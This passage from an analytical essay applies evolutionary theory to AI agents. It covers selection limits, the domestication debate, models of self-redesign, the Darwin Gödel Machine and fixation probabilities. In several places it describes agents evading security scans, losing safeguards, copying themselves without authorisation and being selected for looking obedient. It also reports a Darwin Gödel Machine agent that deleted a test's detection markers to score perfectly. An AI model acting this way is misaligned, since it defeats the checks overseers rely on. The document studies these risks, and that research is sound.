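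The per-generation limit doesn't depend on that calculation, but it is easy to misread. If the agents in a large population each have 10,000 settings, and each setting is right in a random half of the agents, the typical agent has about 5,000 settings right, give or take 50. If only the better half of the agents leave copies, the average rises by about 40. Each setting has then gone from being right in 50 percent of agents to only 50.4 percent, and the information in all those small shifts adds up to about half a bit, even though a gain of 40 settings looks like far more than one bit. Selection can therefore improve thousands of traits slightly at the same time. It can continue at this rate only if the agents exchange parts, because otherwise the good settings stay scattered across separate lineages.

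### Whether one step of selection is enough

Yudkowsky's conditions apply to complex adaptations, and one reader objected that a dangerous change may not need any new complexity. If a separate circuit stops self-copying nanobots after a certain number of copies, a mutation that breaks the circuit creates nothing new, but the mutant's descendants could multiply until they ran out of material.

The same could happen with agents whose instructions allow them to replace only copies that have stopped. Suppose a population of a million such agents makes ten million copies a year, and one copy in a million loses the restriction. About ten unrestricted agents will appear each year. If one of them copies itself daily, and its copies do the same, it will have about a million descendants after 20 days.

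This is consistent with the limit on information. Going from one in a million to half the population takes 19 bits, and 20 doublings can supply up to 20. The harmful change arises in one step but still takes 20 generations to spread. Harsher selection works faster. In the earlier example, three security scans raised the share of evasive agents from 0.1 to 99.2 percent. That required about 10 bits, and scans that deleted so many agents could have supplied up to 13.

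The objection is weaker if several safeguards have to fail before a variant gains anything. With three independent safeguards, each lost in one copy in a million, the chance that a single copy loses all three is one in a billion billion. However, losses can build up unnoticed. After 1,000 generations without repair, about one agent in 1,000 will lack any given safeguard and one in a billion will lack all three. Reinstalling the safeguards in every new copy would prevent this buildup.

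AI agents are more exposed to one-step changes than the imagined nanobots, because training has already given them complicated abilities. If a model can already write code and rent a server, those abilities don't have to evolve. Selection only has to make some existing behaviour more common, and a few bits may be enough for that.

### Godfrey-Smith's scale, from marginal to paradigmatic

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They ask how closely AI resembles the populations for which Darwin's theory works best, using a framework that Godfrey-Smith introduced in a 2009 book. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Paradigmatic cases, such as most animals, lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further away. Empires are marginal because they grow at one another's expense without having clear offspring. The cells of a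 growing body do reproduce, but they are marginal because which of them multiply doesn't depend on differences in fitness.

| Dimension | Paradigmatic population | AI systems that companies sell |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | High, with occasional errors | Exact for a copied file, loose for a newly trained successor |
| Fitness landscape (how success varies with design) | Smooth, so similar designs do about equally well | Mostly unknown |
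| Reproductive specialisation | Only certain cells, such as eggs and sperm, pass on traits | Chats don't alter the weights, but an agent may pass on its memory |
| Source of success | The individual's own traits | Also price, marketing and existing customers |
| Variation | Small and undirected | Often large and deliberate |
| Ancestry | A few parents | Many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | Blind | By people with some foresight |

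Boudry and Friederich base their case mainly on the entries on variation, ancestry and selection, and they regard selection as the most important. In their view, even if the variation is random, an intelligent selector largely determines which traits win. They also complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where AI falls on several of these dimensions, such as whether most mutations would be copying errors or changes that designers introduce.

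The framework is useful for rebutting the inference that AI agents will become ruthless because selection is happening among them. It is less useful for predicting how fast a population will change, since several of the features that make AI a marginal case, such as borrowing from competitors and making large deliberate changes, also let it change faster.

### AI as a domesticated population

Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. Sheep are domesticated because farmers decide which ones breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. An animal population goes feral when it escapes and regains control of its breeding. Boudry and Friederich think AI is still fully domesticated by this standard.

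Hendrycks says in an appendix that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree with respect to Lewontin's conditions. But they think Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI depends on selection being blind, and that he moves from the broad meaning of natural selection to the narrow one without justification. They also think domesticated systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced the American Bully XL, a dog that sometimes endangers its own owner, and an army could breed AI systems for lethality while fully controlling their reproduction.

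Competition between companies doesn't necessarily select for danger either. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because accidents were bad for business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and that its designers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft. A further difference is that everybody can see a plane crash, whereas customers may never find out that an AI system has misled them, and so may not punish the company responsible.

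An AI system might also work out what its breeders want and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which pretends for its own benefit must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it needs to prove. But selection can favor the appearance of obedience even if no system starts with a selfish motive. Suppose a safety score is the sum of two heritable traits that vary independently and equally, actual obedience and a knack for looking obedient in tests. If developers copy the systems with the highest scores, both traits will rise at the same rate. Boudry and Friederich make a stronger point when they add that such a build-up would take many generations, during which designers would have to miss it or fail to respond.

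### The exchange of 2026

Müller and colleagues criticised the comparison with domestication as too reassuring in an April 2026 article in *PNAS*. Boudry answered in an essay, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. The journal published the letter in July with a short reply from the three authors. Boudry responded to that reply in *What Does AI Want?*

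Boudry argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are no more lacking in central control than medieval crops or dogs were. Thousands of breeders made their own choices, often without much thought, and produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things. He expects a similar variety of users to make it less likely that all AI systems converge on selfishness.

That works for traits on which users disagree, since their preferences partly cancel out, but not for a trait that gets an agent copied whoever the user is, such as being cheap to run. Selection also depends on how many copies are made, not how many people make them. If 99 careful users each make 10 copies of a docile agent and one spammer makes 10,000 copies of an evasive one, 91 percent of the copies will be evasive.

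Boudry agrees that platforms and attackers can undo a company's selection for docility, but he calls this breeding by people with bad intentions and compares it to the tobacco industry's design of addictive cigarettes. The distinction matters for deciding whom to blame and regulate, but it makes little difference to an agent's traits. An agent that criminals have bred to evade filters is just as evasive as one that evolved the ability without deliberate breeding.

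Müller and colleagues worry that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, will close the gap in ability that keeps people in control. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which developers have improved for decades without making them any harder to control. But chess programs can only choose moves, so they lack the opportunity to evade people that an agent with a command line has. The July reply cites recent cases of unauthorised self-copying as a reason for urgency.

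The two sides are partly talking about different traits. Boudry denies that intelligence brings a desire to escape, while his opponents worry that it brings the ability. Selection for intelligence could increase the ability while leaving the desire unchanged. An agent that was able to escape might then do so because someone told it to, or because escaping helped with a task.

Boudry accepts the warning from Müller and colleagues that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. Dog breeders, for example, knew nothing about genes. His earlier paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous, an example that is useful to both sides. Breeders did make dangerous mistakes, but they could recover from them because a bad potato stays in the field until someone digs it up.

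Müller and colleagues wrote that AI systems are already skilled at deception and have hidden triggers that survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry attributes apparent deception to training on human writing, since a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will continue the story. He also says that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces their fitness. In his later essay he argues that a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, whereas a moth with deceptive wing patterns has more offspring because of them.

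The claim about fitness is testable and probably too strong. Companies select against deception they detect. But if customers keep an agent that reports finishing every job and drop one that admits it failed, deception affects which agent gets copied. The sign of the overall covariance depends on how often people catch the lies.

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that its agents are selected to reproduce mainly by their scores on two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, both chosen by people. That places it firmly in the breeder scenario. Müller and colleagues had also asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, and that AI has no such history. They replied that they had meant that people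 knew the routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them.

If agents did go feral, Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. He calls computer viruses and worms a natural experiment in self-spreading software that has run since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation. That record is reassuring about the strength of cyber defences but less so about evolution, because, as he and Friederich noted, most viruses copy themselves without heritable variation.

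In his latest essay, Boudry argues that the precautionary principle covers the harms of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. When Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, for example, they withheld protection against a disease that caused far more clots. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, as do Müller and colleagues. In practice, they therefore disagree mostly about how much further precautions should go, and how urgently.

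### How many generations a selfish drive would take

Boudry wrote in his first essay that a desire for self-preservation or dominance must either come from direct programming or "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". *What Does AI Want?* gives the figure as "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". He gives no calculation or source for either figure, and the two differ by a factor of about a thousand. At one generation an hour, a thousand generations take six weeks and a million take 114 years. At one generation a week, they take 19 years and about 19,000 years.

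A rough calculation shows when such figures would be right. It assumes that one agent in a million already has a perfectly heritable tendency that helps it get copied, and it leaves out the risk that the tendency dies out by chance.

| Selection coefficient (*s*) | Generations until half the population has the trait |
|---|---|
| 1 (twice as many copies) | 20 |
| 0.1 | 145 |
| 0.01 | about 1,400 |
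| 0.001 | about 14,000 |
| 0.00001 | about 1.4 million |

A tendency with an advantage of 1 percent or less could therefore plausibly take thousands of generations to spread, but only one with hardly any advantage would take millions. A drive that selection had to build from nothing would take longer. If it required 100 successive changes, each giving a 10 percent advantage and appearing as soon as half the population had the previous one, it would take about 14,500 generations.

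Feral animals show that selection can work faster when it restores an old trait. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* notes that feralisation usually reactivates the mechanisms behind reactive aggression, although feral animals keep some domestic traits. *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral* (Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that feral mink have regained the brain size their ancestors lost on farms. People have farmed mink only since the nineteenth century, and mink breed once a year, so the loss and recovery together took fewer than 200 generations.

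AI has no wild ancestor to revert to. A reader of Boudry's first essay argued that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors' breeders limited what they could become. Docile AI might stay largely docile for the same reason.

But Boudry's own explanation of deceptive behaviour suggests that survival behaviour might not have to evolve from scratch. Language models can already imitate people who lie, hoard money and fight to stay alive, because they learned from what people wrote. Selection doesn't require a drive that persists in every situation, which Boudry rightly distinguishes from imitating a survivor in a story. If a line in an agent's instructions or memory makes it act like a survivor often enough to leave twice as many copies as other agents, and the copies inherit the line, it could spread from one agent in a million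 to half the population in 20 generations.

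## The view that deliberate redesign will outrun selection

Yudkowsky's limit of about one bit per generation does not apply to designers, or to agents that rewrite themselves. Redesign could therefore change agents long before natural selection does, so how many agents or generations selection needs may be the wrong question. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, trace this idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who predicted that artificial organisms could take control of their own evolution, and that it would then run far faster than biological evolution. Lo and Zhao built a model to calculate how much faster it would be.

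### A population that bets on two outcomes

In the model, every individual chooses between two actions, and only one of them succeeds in any generation. For example, each agent might rent a server from host A or host B. In every generation, one host shuts down and its agents disappear, while each agent on the other host leaves *m* copies. Host A survives with probability *p*. All the agents in a lineage inherit the same probability *f* of choosing host A.

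In a large lineage, a share *f* of the agents will be on host A. The lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* when A survives and by *m*(1 − *f*) when B does. Growth compounds, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

growth rate = *p* ln(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *f*))

A lineage does best over the long run when *f*, the share of its agents on host A, equals *p*, the probability that A survives. If A survives 60 percent of the time, the best lineage keeps 60 percent of its agents there. A lineage with all its agents on A would do better in most generations, but the first failure of A would wipe it out.

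The growth that a lineage loses by having the wrong *f* is:

lost growth = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the true probability divided by the assumed one, then averages these logarithms using the true probabilities as weights. It is zero if the two sets match and positive otherwise. Here the true probabilities are the hosts' probabilities of surviving, and the assumed ones are the shares of its agents that the lineage puts on each host.

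If A survives 60 percent of the time but a lineage keeps only 40 percent of its agents on A, its log growth rate is lower than that of a lineage with 60 percent on A by 0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.4 ln(0.667) = 0.081 per generation. The lineage with the better split outgrows it by about 8 percent per generation, a selection coefficient of about 0.08. With half its agents on A, a lineage loses only 0.020. Halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter because, near the optimum, the loss grows with the square of the error.

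### Three ways of adapting to a change

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that Host A survives 60 percent of the time instead of 40 percent. One agent in 10,000 already has the new best split, and the rest have the old one. The adaptation time is the number of generations until the population's lost growth falls to a chosen fraction of its initial value.

Under Darwinian evolution, agents keep the split they inherit, and only the shares of the two lineages change. The ratio of new-split to old-split agents rises by half when A survives and falls by a third when B survives. A survives more often, so the ratio rises by about 8 percent per generation in the long run, and the new split takes about 114 generations to reach half the population. In simulations, lost growth took 145 generations to fall to 1 percent of its initial value.

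If the better type starts out ten times rarer, adaptation takes about 28 generations longer. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. It has no upper limit, because the type can be arbitrarily rare, but it grows slowly. Starting from one agent in a billion would take about 290 generations, only twice as long as starting from one in 10,000. A useful variant that doesn't exist yet is a more serious problem for selection. The model leaves out mutation, so if no agent has the new split, the population never adapts.

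Under Lamarckian evolution, the agents with the old split also learn and pass on what they learn. In each generation they close a fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the new optimum. With λ = 0.1, a tenth of the gap remains after 22 generations. Because the loss of growth depends on the square of the gap, it falls to about 1 percent of its initial value. This takes no longer if no agent started with the right split.

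Under agent-directed evolution, the learning agents also generate *n* variants of their behaviour in each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap to the optimum, up to ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the optimum, and learning then closes a tenth of the remaining gap. The simulations in the table use ρ = 0.5.

| Mechanism | Generations until 10% of the loss remains | Generations until 1% remains |
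|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 2 variants | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Extra variants soon stop helping because even the best one can close only half the gap. With unlimited variants, reaching 1 percent would still take three generations. If a single variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the benefit of adding variants would grow without limit, but only logarithmically. With *n* variants, the logarithm of the gap would fall by an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* per generation, which is 1 for one variant, 2.9 for ten and 9.8 for 10,000.

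An agent whose only goal is speed should therefore generate as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which ran about 10,000 agents at once for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. An agent that also needs to limit its use of resources should generate far fewer. If each variant uses a twentieth of the resources of the learning step, and λ is 0.1, the number of variants that minimizes total resource use is nine when ρ = 1, five when ρ = 0.5 and three when ρ = 0.2.

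Slow learning can make adaptation take longer than selection alone. With λ = 0.01, Lamarckian adaptation takes 223 generations, compared with 145 for selection without learning. Learning at this rate makes the old-split agents slightly better, so the better lineage replaces them more slowly, but they take a long time to become good themselves. In this example, learning is faster in the long run only if λ exceeds about 0.078.

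The model also builds in much of redesign's speed by assuming that every variant moves in the right direction and that the evaluator can always tell which one has moved furthest. Whether real agents can redesign themselves this reliably is an empirical question.

### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. If the best split is 60 percent on host A but the evaluator rewards agents for approaching some other figure, the agents converge on that figure as fast as they would have converged on the right one. Generating more variants makes them converge sooner. Their measured performance improves throughout, but they never recover some of the lost growth.

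The population can still recover if a separate lineage has kept the right split, because selection depends on which agents actually leave copies. How fast it recovers depends on how bad the mistake is. The following figures come from the model's formulas and assume that the agents have already reached the evaluator's target, with one in 10,000 still using the right split.

| Share on host A that the evaluator rewards (best: 60%) | Growth lost per generation | Generations until the right split reaches half the population |
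|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.19 | 48 |
| 50% | 0.020 | about 460 |
| 58% | 0.0008 | about 11,000 |

Selection corrects large mistakes quickly but barely corrects small ones. Its corrections only favour whatever leaves more copies, so if an evaluator rewards honesty but dishonest agents get copied more, selection will undo the evaluator's work.

### Self-designing AI as a branching tree

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models redesign without assuming that it moves towards a target. He starts from a standard biological model in which organisms mutate at random among a fixed set of types, and a later mutation can reverse an earlier one. He replaces this with a tree that grows in one direction. Each point on the tree is a program, and its branches lead to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. People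 set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get, but they don't control which successors it proposes.

In the Price equation, selection still raises average fitness through the covariance term. But one round of redesign can change a program completely, so the transmission term can be large and of either sign, and average fitness need not rise. In the simplest counterexample, every program designs exactly one successor, which is less fit than the program that designed it. Selection has no effect because all programs leave the same number of successors, and fitness can fall to zero.

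A capable AI might design worse successors because it misjudges them or because, as Harris points out, a temporary loss may be a necessary step towards later success. Long-run success in the model therefore depends on a program's whole line of descendants. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the line multiplies per generation over the long run. Suppose program X multiplies by 3 in its first generation but designs successors that only replace themselves, while program Y and all its successors multiply by 1.5. X's line is ahead at first, but Y's overtakes it in the third generation and eventually makes up nearly the whole population.

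Harris then asks what would guarantee progress. One possible condition is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run average growth then can't fall below η times the best reachable fitness, but that floor can be low. If η is 0.1 and the best reachable fitness is 2, the floor is only 0.2.

A stronger condition does guarantee progress. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the best value that any line of designs can reach or approach. Bad redesign can no longer eliminate good designs, because their locked copies keep multiplying and outgrow everything less fit. In the long run, locked copies make up almost all of the population.

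This result weakens the idea that design makes the biological conditions irrelevant. In Harris's model, design produces the good programs, but exact copying preserves them and selection makes them common. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking isn't enough to keep bad designs rare, because each breakthrough can outnumber the older locked copies and produce new failed successors.

In the model, evolution under the locking condition maximises both capability and the ability to deceive evaluators, if each adds to fitness and the two vary independently. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though he accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

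### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thoroughly studied real case, a system of the same name that starts from a single coding agent. The underlying language model stays fixed, and the agents change only the program around it, such as their editing tools and the way they check their work. In each step, a second language model reads the record of an agent's failed task and proposes a general improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make a child. Children that can still edit code join an archive, and the rest are discarded.

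People set the selection criteria, as Boudry pointed out. Zhang and colleagues chose the coding tests, the rule for joining the archive and the formula for choosing parents, and the agents could not change any of them. The formula favours agents with high scores and few children. If two agents are childless, one that solves 50 percent of the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20 percent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it is about as likely to be chosen as the weaker agent, if that agent is still childless.

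Zhang and colleagues do not let agents edit the selection process, leaving that to future work. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also make the procedure for modifying agents editable. An agent then has more control over how it changes, but not necessarily over the test that determines whether a change is kept.

Over 80 steps, the best score on the SWE-bench problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed. The best score was 39 percent when the original agent did all the editing. It was 23 percent when every working child replaced its parent regardless of its score, so redesign without selection achieved very little.

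*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the published records to test whether the edits were directed at all. For each edit, the system usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. If that failure guides the edit, the child should fix the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, children fixed the chosen task 8.3 percent of the time and the others 11.6 percent. The test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

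Selection can still make progress with edits like these because their effects vary so much. By He's estimate, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If they follow a bell curve around zero, the best of ten edits will on average be about 10 points better than the parent. In He's simulations, edits with an average effect of zero, combined with the system's own selection rules, produced a median best score of 51 percent, compared with the 50 percent observed. Selection could therefore have produced the improvement without directed edits, though the simulations don't prove that it did.

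The edits were still far better than random changes to code, which would usually break the program. When agents edited themselves, 49 percent of attempts produced a working agent, compared with 33 percent when the original agent did the editing. The language model apparently helped by proposing plausible changes, even if it couldn't predict which ones would improve the agent. The runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which are much weaker than current models, so newer systems may choose better edits.

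In He's experiments with small models, one model saw a question it had failed, along with the answer, and rewrote the instructions. The rewrite fixed that question 52 percent of the time and the model's other failures 27 percent of the time, but the overall score fell by 19 points because many answers that had been right became wrong. In tests with deliberately planted faulty rules that caused many failures at once, similar edits raised the score by 5 points. Directed redesign seems most useful when many failures have one cause that an agent can identify and repair.

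The Darwin Gödel Machine also shows selection acting on the wrong target. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for no longer inventing the results of tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage by removing the markers that the test used to detect invented results, despite instructions to leave them alone. Selection favoured cheating even though the test was automated and objective, as Harris recommends.

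### The thresholds that remain

Redesign most clearly reduces the need to wait for useful mutations to arise by chance. It can also reduce the number of generations, from 145 to about six in Lo and Zhao's example. But a generation in their model is one cycle of improvement, and a cycle of redesign may take longer than a cycle of copying. The main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks, or roughly eight hours per agent with two agents in production at a time. At that rate, six cycles of redesign would take two days, while 145 generations of copying at ten minutes each would take about one. Selection could therefore be faster where copying is very quick and redesign requires long tests.

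Inheritance matters as much as before, because the learning rate λ is the fraction of the gap an agent closes by learning, multiplied by the fraction of that improvement its copies inherit. An agent that closes half the gap but passes on a fifth of its improvement has a λ of 0.1. If it passes on only a fiftieth, λ is 0.01, and the population adapts more slowly than if no agent had learned anything. In the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the slope of children's scores on their parents' was 0.65, so most of a parent's advantage carried over to its children.

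Lineages also continue to compete. If redesign makes all agents equally good at choosing hosts, selection on that trait stops, but it continues on any other trait that affects copying. An agent that redesigns itself to serve its owner better can still be outcompeted by one that spends the same effort on making copies. Some developers already select for the success of whole lineages. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the productivity of an agent's descendants to guide its search, an idea close to Harris's lineage exponent. Competition may become less clear-cut when lineages share what they learn. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) can base an edit on how agents from different lineages handled the same task, which Harris's strictly branching tree doesn't allow.

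Neither mathematical model can be used to calculate how many agents are needed, because both leave out drift. Lo and Zhao assume lineages so large that exactly a share *f* of the agents chooses host A. But in a population of 10,000, their better-adapted lineage would start as a single agent, with a 48 percent chance of choosing the host that shuts down and leaving no copies. Harris tracks shares of a population, and these shares can be arbitrarily small. If a real population had ten agents with the best design, and each made one successor that had a 1 percent chance of being a locked copy, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the ten successors was a locked copy.

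The Darwin Gödel Machine made progress with only about 40 working agents. This was enough because its developers tested most of them on dozens of tasks and kept every working agent in an archive, so one unlucky result could not eliminate a good design. Agents that had to survive on their own would have no archive, and a good design could disappear if the few agents that carried it did not survive.

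## How many agents are needed for selection to outweigh chance

If one agent in a population of 10,000 self-copying agents acquires instructions that give it a 1 percent advantage, it will leave 1.01 copies on average. But if the copies arise independently of each other, there is a 36 percent chance that it leaves none, in which case the improvement disappears after one generation. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* that early losses like this keep most advantageous variants from spreading, even in very large populations.

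The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the odds in 1927. Call the chance that a new variant's line survives *u*. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out, so when the number of copies is random with an average of 1 + *s*:

1 − *u* = exp(−(1 + *s*)*u*)

Here exp(*y*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *y*. For small advantages the solution is about 2*s*, so a new variant with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of surviving.

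*Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, 2*s*/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that individuals leave. The paper compares *s* to a signal and σ² to noise. In Haldane's case, σ² is about 1. If a few lucky agents leave most of the copies and σ² is 10, the same improvement has a 0.2 percent chance.

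### The fixation formula

Haldane's result is for large populations. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived a formula that also covers small ones. For clones, the chance that a variant which starts in one agent eventually spreads to the whole population is:

*u* = (1 − exp(−2*s* *Ne*/*N*)) / (1 − exp(−2*Ne* *s*))

*N* is the actual number of agents, *Ne* is the effective population size, and *s* is the selection coefficient, which is negative for a harmful variant. Kimura wrote the formula for organisms with two copies of each gene, so his denominator has a 4 instead of a 2. He noted that the method also works for asexual reproduction.

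The formula compares the effects of selection and drift. When a share *x* of the agents carries the variant, selection raises that share by about *s* *x*(1 − *x*) per generation. Drift moves it up or down at random, with a variance of *x*(1 − *x*)/*Ne*. Dividing the increase from selection by the variance from drift gives *Ne* × *s*, so the strength of selection relative to drift doesn't depend on the variant's current share. The denominator of the formula covers shares from 0 to 1, and the numerator covers shares from 0 to 1/*N*, the share held by a single carrier.

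The following chances are for populations in which *Ne* equals *N*.

| Number of agents | Neutral variant | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | about 4 in 100 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.0% | practically zero |

Among ten agents, a slightly good variant is about as likely to take over as a slightly bad one. Among 10,000, the good variant is about 200 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the bad one has no realistic chance. The good variant's own chance barely changes between 100 and 10,000 agents, but neutral and harmful variants become far less likely to take over by luck.

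Whether selection or chance dominates depends on *Ne* × *s*. If it is much less than 1, the formula reduces to 1/*N*, the chance that a neutral variant takes over. If it is much greater than 1, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the chance is about 2*s* *Ne*/*N*. In between, the variant is about 2*Ne* *s*/(1 − exp(−2*Ne* *s*)) times as likely to take over as a neutral one. When *Ne* × *s* is 0.1, the variant is only 10 percent more likely to take over than a neutral one. At 1 it is 2.3 times as likely, and at 5 it is ten times as likely.

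There is no sharp threshold, but a reasonable standard is that an advantageous variant should be ten times as likely to take over as a neutral one. This requires an effective population of about 5/*s*, where *s* is the variant's advantage, or 50 agents for an advantage of 10 percent, 500 for 1 percent, and 50,000 for 0.01 percent. Small populations can therefore respond to selection when the advantage is large, and experimenters have seen advantageous variants take over populations of about 100. In a simulation of 20 individuals, Smith and colleagues gave a variant an advantage of 12.5 percent, which raises its chance of taking over from 1 in 20 to between 1 in 5 and 1 in 4.

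A variant is much less likely to be lost by chance if it starts in many agents. With *k* initial carriers, the exponent in the numerator is *k* times as large as with one. If the variant has a 1 percent advantage in a large population, 100 carriers give it an 86 percent chance of taking over, and 200 give it a 98 percent chance. Developers who install an improvement in hundreds of agents at once therefore avoid most of the chance losses that occur when a random mutation starts in a single agent.

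The formula assumes that the variant doesn't affect the size of the population, but Joshi and colleagues modeled variants that do. For example, an agent might discover cheap servers and publish the address, so that every agent can make more copies while the discoverer keeps a 1 percent advantage. If the population grows in proportion to the variant's share, from 100 agents at the start to 1,000 once all carry it, their model gives the variant about a 4.7 percent chance of spreading to every agent, instead of 2.3 percent. Growth matters most while the variant is rare, because a few unlucky deaths can then eliminate it. In populations that are very large from the start, the chance is again the usual 2*s*.

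### Why the number of running instances is misleading

The sums so far set *Ne* equal to *N*, which is true only in an idealised population. Wright (1931), in *Evolution in Mendelian Populations*, laid the groundwork for the model that biologists use as a yardstick. Each member of a new generation gets its parent at random from the whole of the previous generation, so the number of offspring per parent has a variance of about 1. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, applied the same idea to traits that people learn from each other. For a population of constant size, they use:

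*Ne* = (*N* − 1)/σ²

If all agents leave similar numbers of copies, *Ne* can exceed *N*. *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* gives the example of bacteria that all divide in two, with half of the daughter cells surviving at random. The variance in surviving offspring is 1/2, so *Ne* is twice *N*. Unequal reproduction lowers *Ne*, and reproduction can be extremely unequal among software agents because one file can be copied any number of times.

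Suppose operators shut down 10,000 agents every week and restart 10,000 from the files of ten, which they pick without regard to the trait. Each of the ten leaves about 1,000 copies, and the other 9,990 leave none. The variance in copies per agent is about 1,000, so *Ne* is about 10. Deffner and colleagues show that *Ne* in such a system is the number of parents.

Suppose one agent has a variant that makes it crash slightly less often, so that it is 1 percent more likely to be available when the operators pick. With ten parents, the variant's chance of taking over is 0.0110 percent, only 10 percent higher than the 0.0100 percent chance for a neutral variant. With 10,000 independently reproducing agents, the same advantage would make it about 200 times as likely as a neutral variant to take over.

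When operators choose parents by test score, they increase *s* as well as reducing *Ne*. Suppose a heritable trait raises an agent's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the rest of the score is luck that varies from round to round. If only the top ten of 10,000 agents become parents, the trait makes an agent about 39 percent more likely to be one of them, but *Ne* is only about 10, so *Ne* × *s* is about 4. If the top half become parents, the advantage is only 8 percent, but *Ne* is about 5,000, so *Ne* × *s* is about 400. Choosing only the top ten changes the population faster, but it loses most good variants by chance. A new variant with this trait has less than a 0.1 percent chance of taking over when the top ten become parents, compared with roughly 8 percent when the top half do.

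Chance differences in fitness that aren't inherited also lower *Ne*. *Not Quite Lost in Translation*, a paper on errors in how cells make proteins, uses the formula *Ne* = *N*/(1 + *c*²), where *c* is the standard deviation of fitness divided by its average. Suppose agents' expected numbers of copies vary because of the jobs they happen to get. If the standard deviation is three times the average, 10,000 agents have an effective size of 1,000.

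A single population crash can lower the effective size long afterwards. In an example from Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 that fell to ten individuals in one of the last ten generations has an effective size of only about 92 over that period. Among agents, a security scan or a hosting company's bankruptcy could cause such a bottleneck. Humans number nearly 8 billion but have a genetic effective size of around 10,000, possibly because of past bottlenecks.

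Even a very large population does little to reduce the role of chance when a variant's advantage fluctuates and all its carriers are affected alike. Kimura considered a variant whose advantage varies at random between generations. In one case, the average advantage is a tenth of the variance, for example an average of 1 percent with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If such a variant has reached 1 percent of a huge population, its chance of taking over is about 3 percent. With a steady 1 percent advantage, it would be almost certain to take over, because 1 percent of a huge population is a great many carriers. The *Ne* × *s* rule is therefore reliable only when the advantage is fairly steady.

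### The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem

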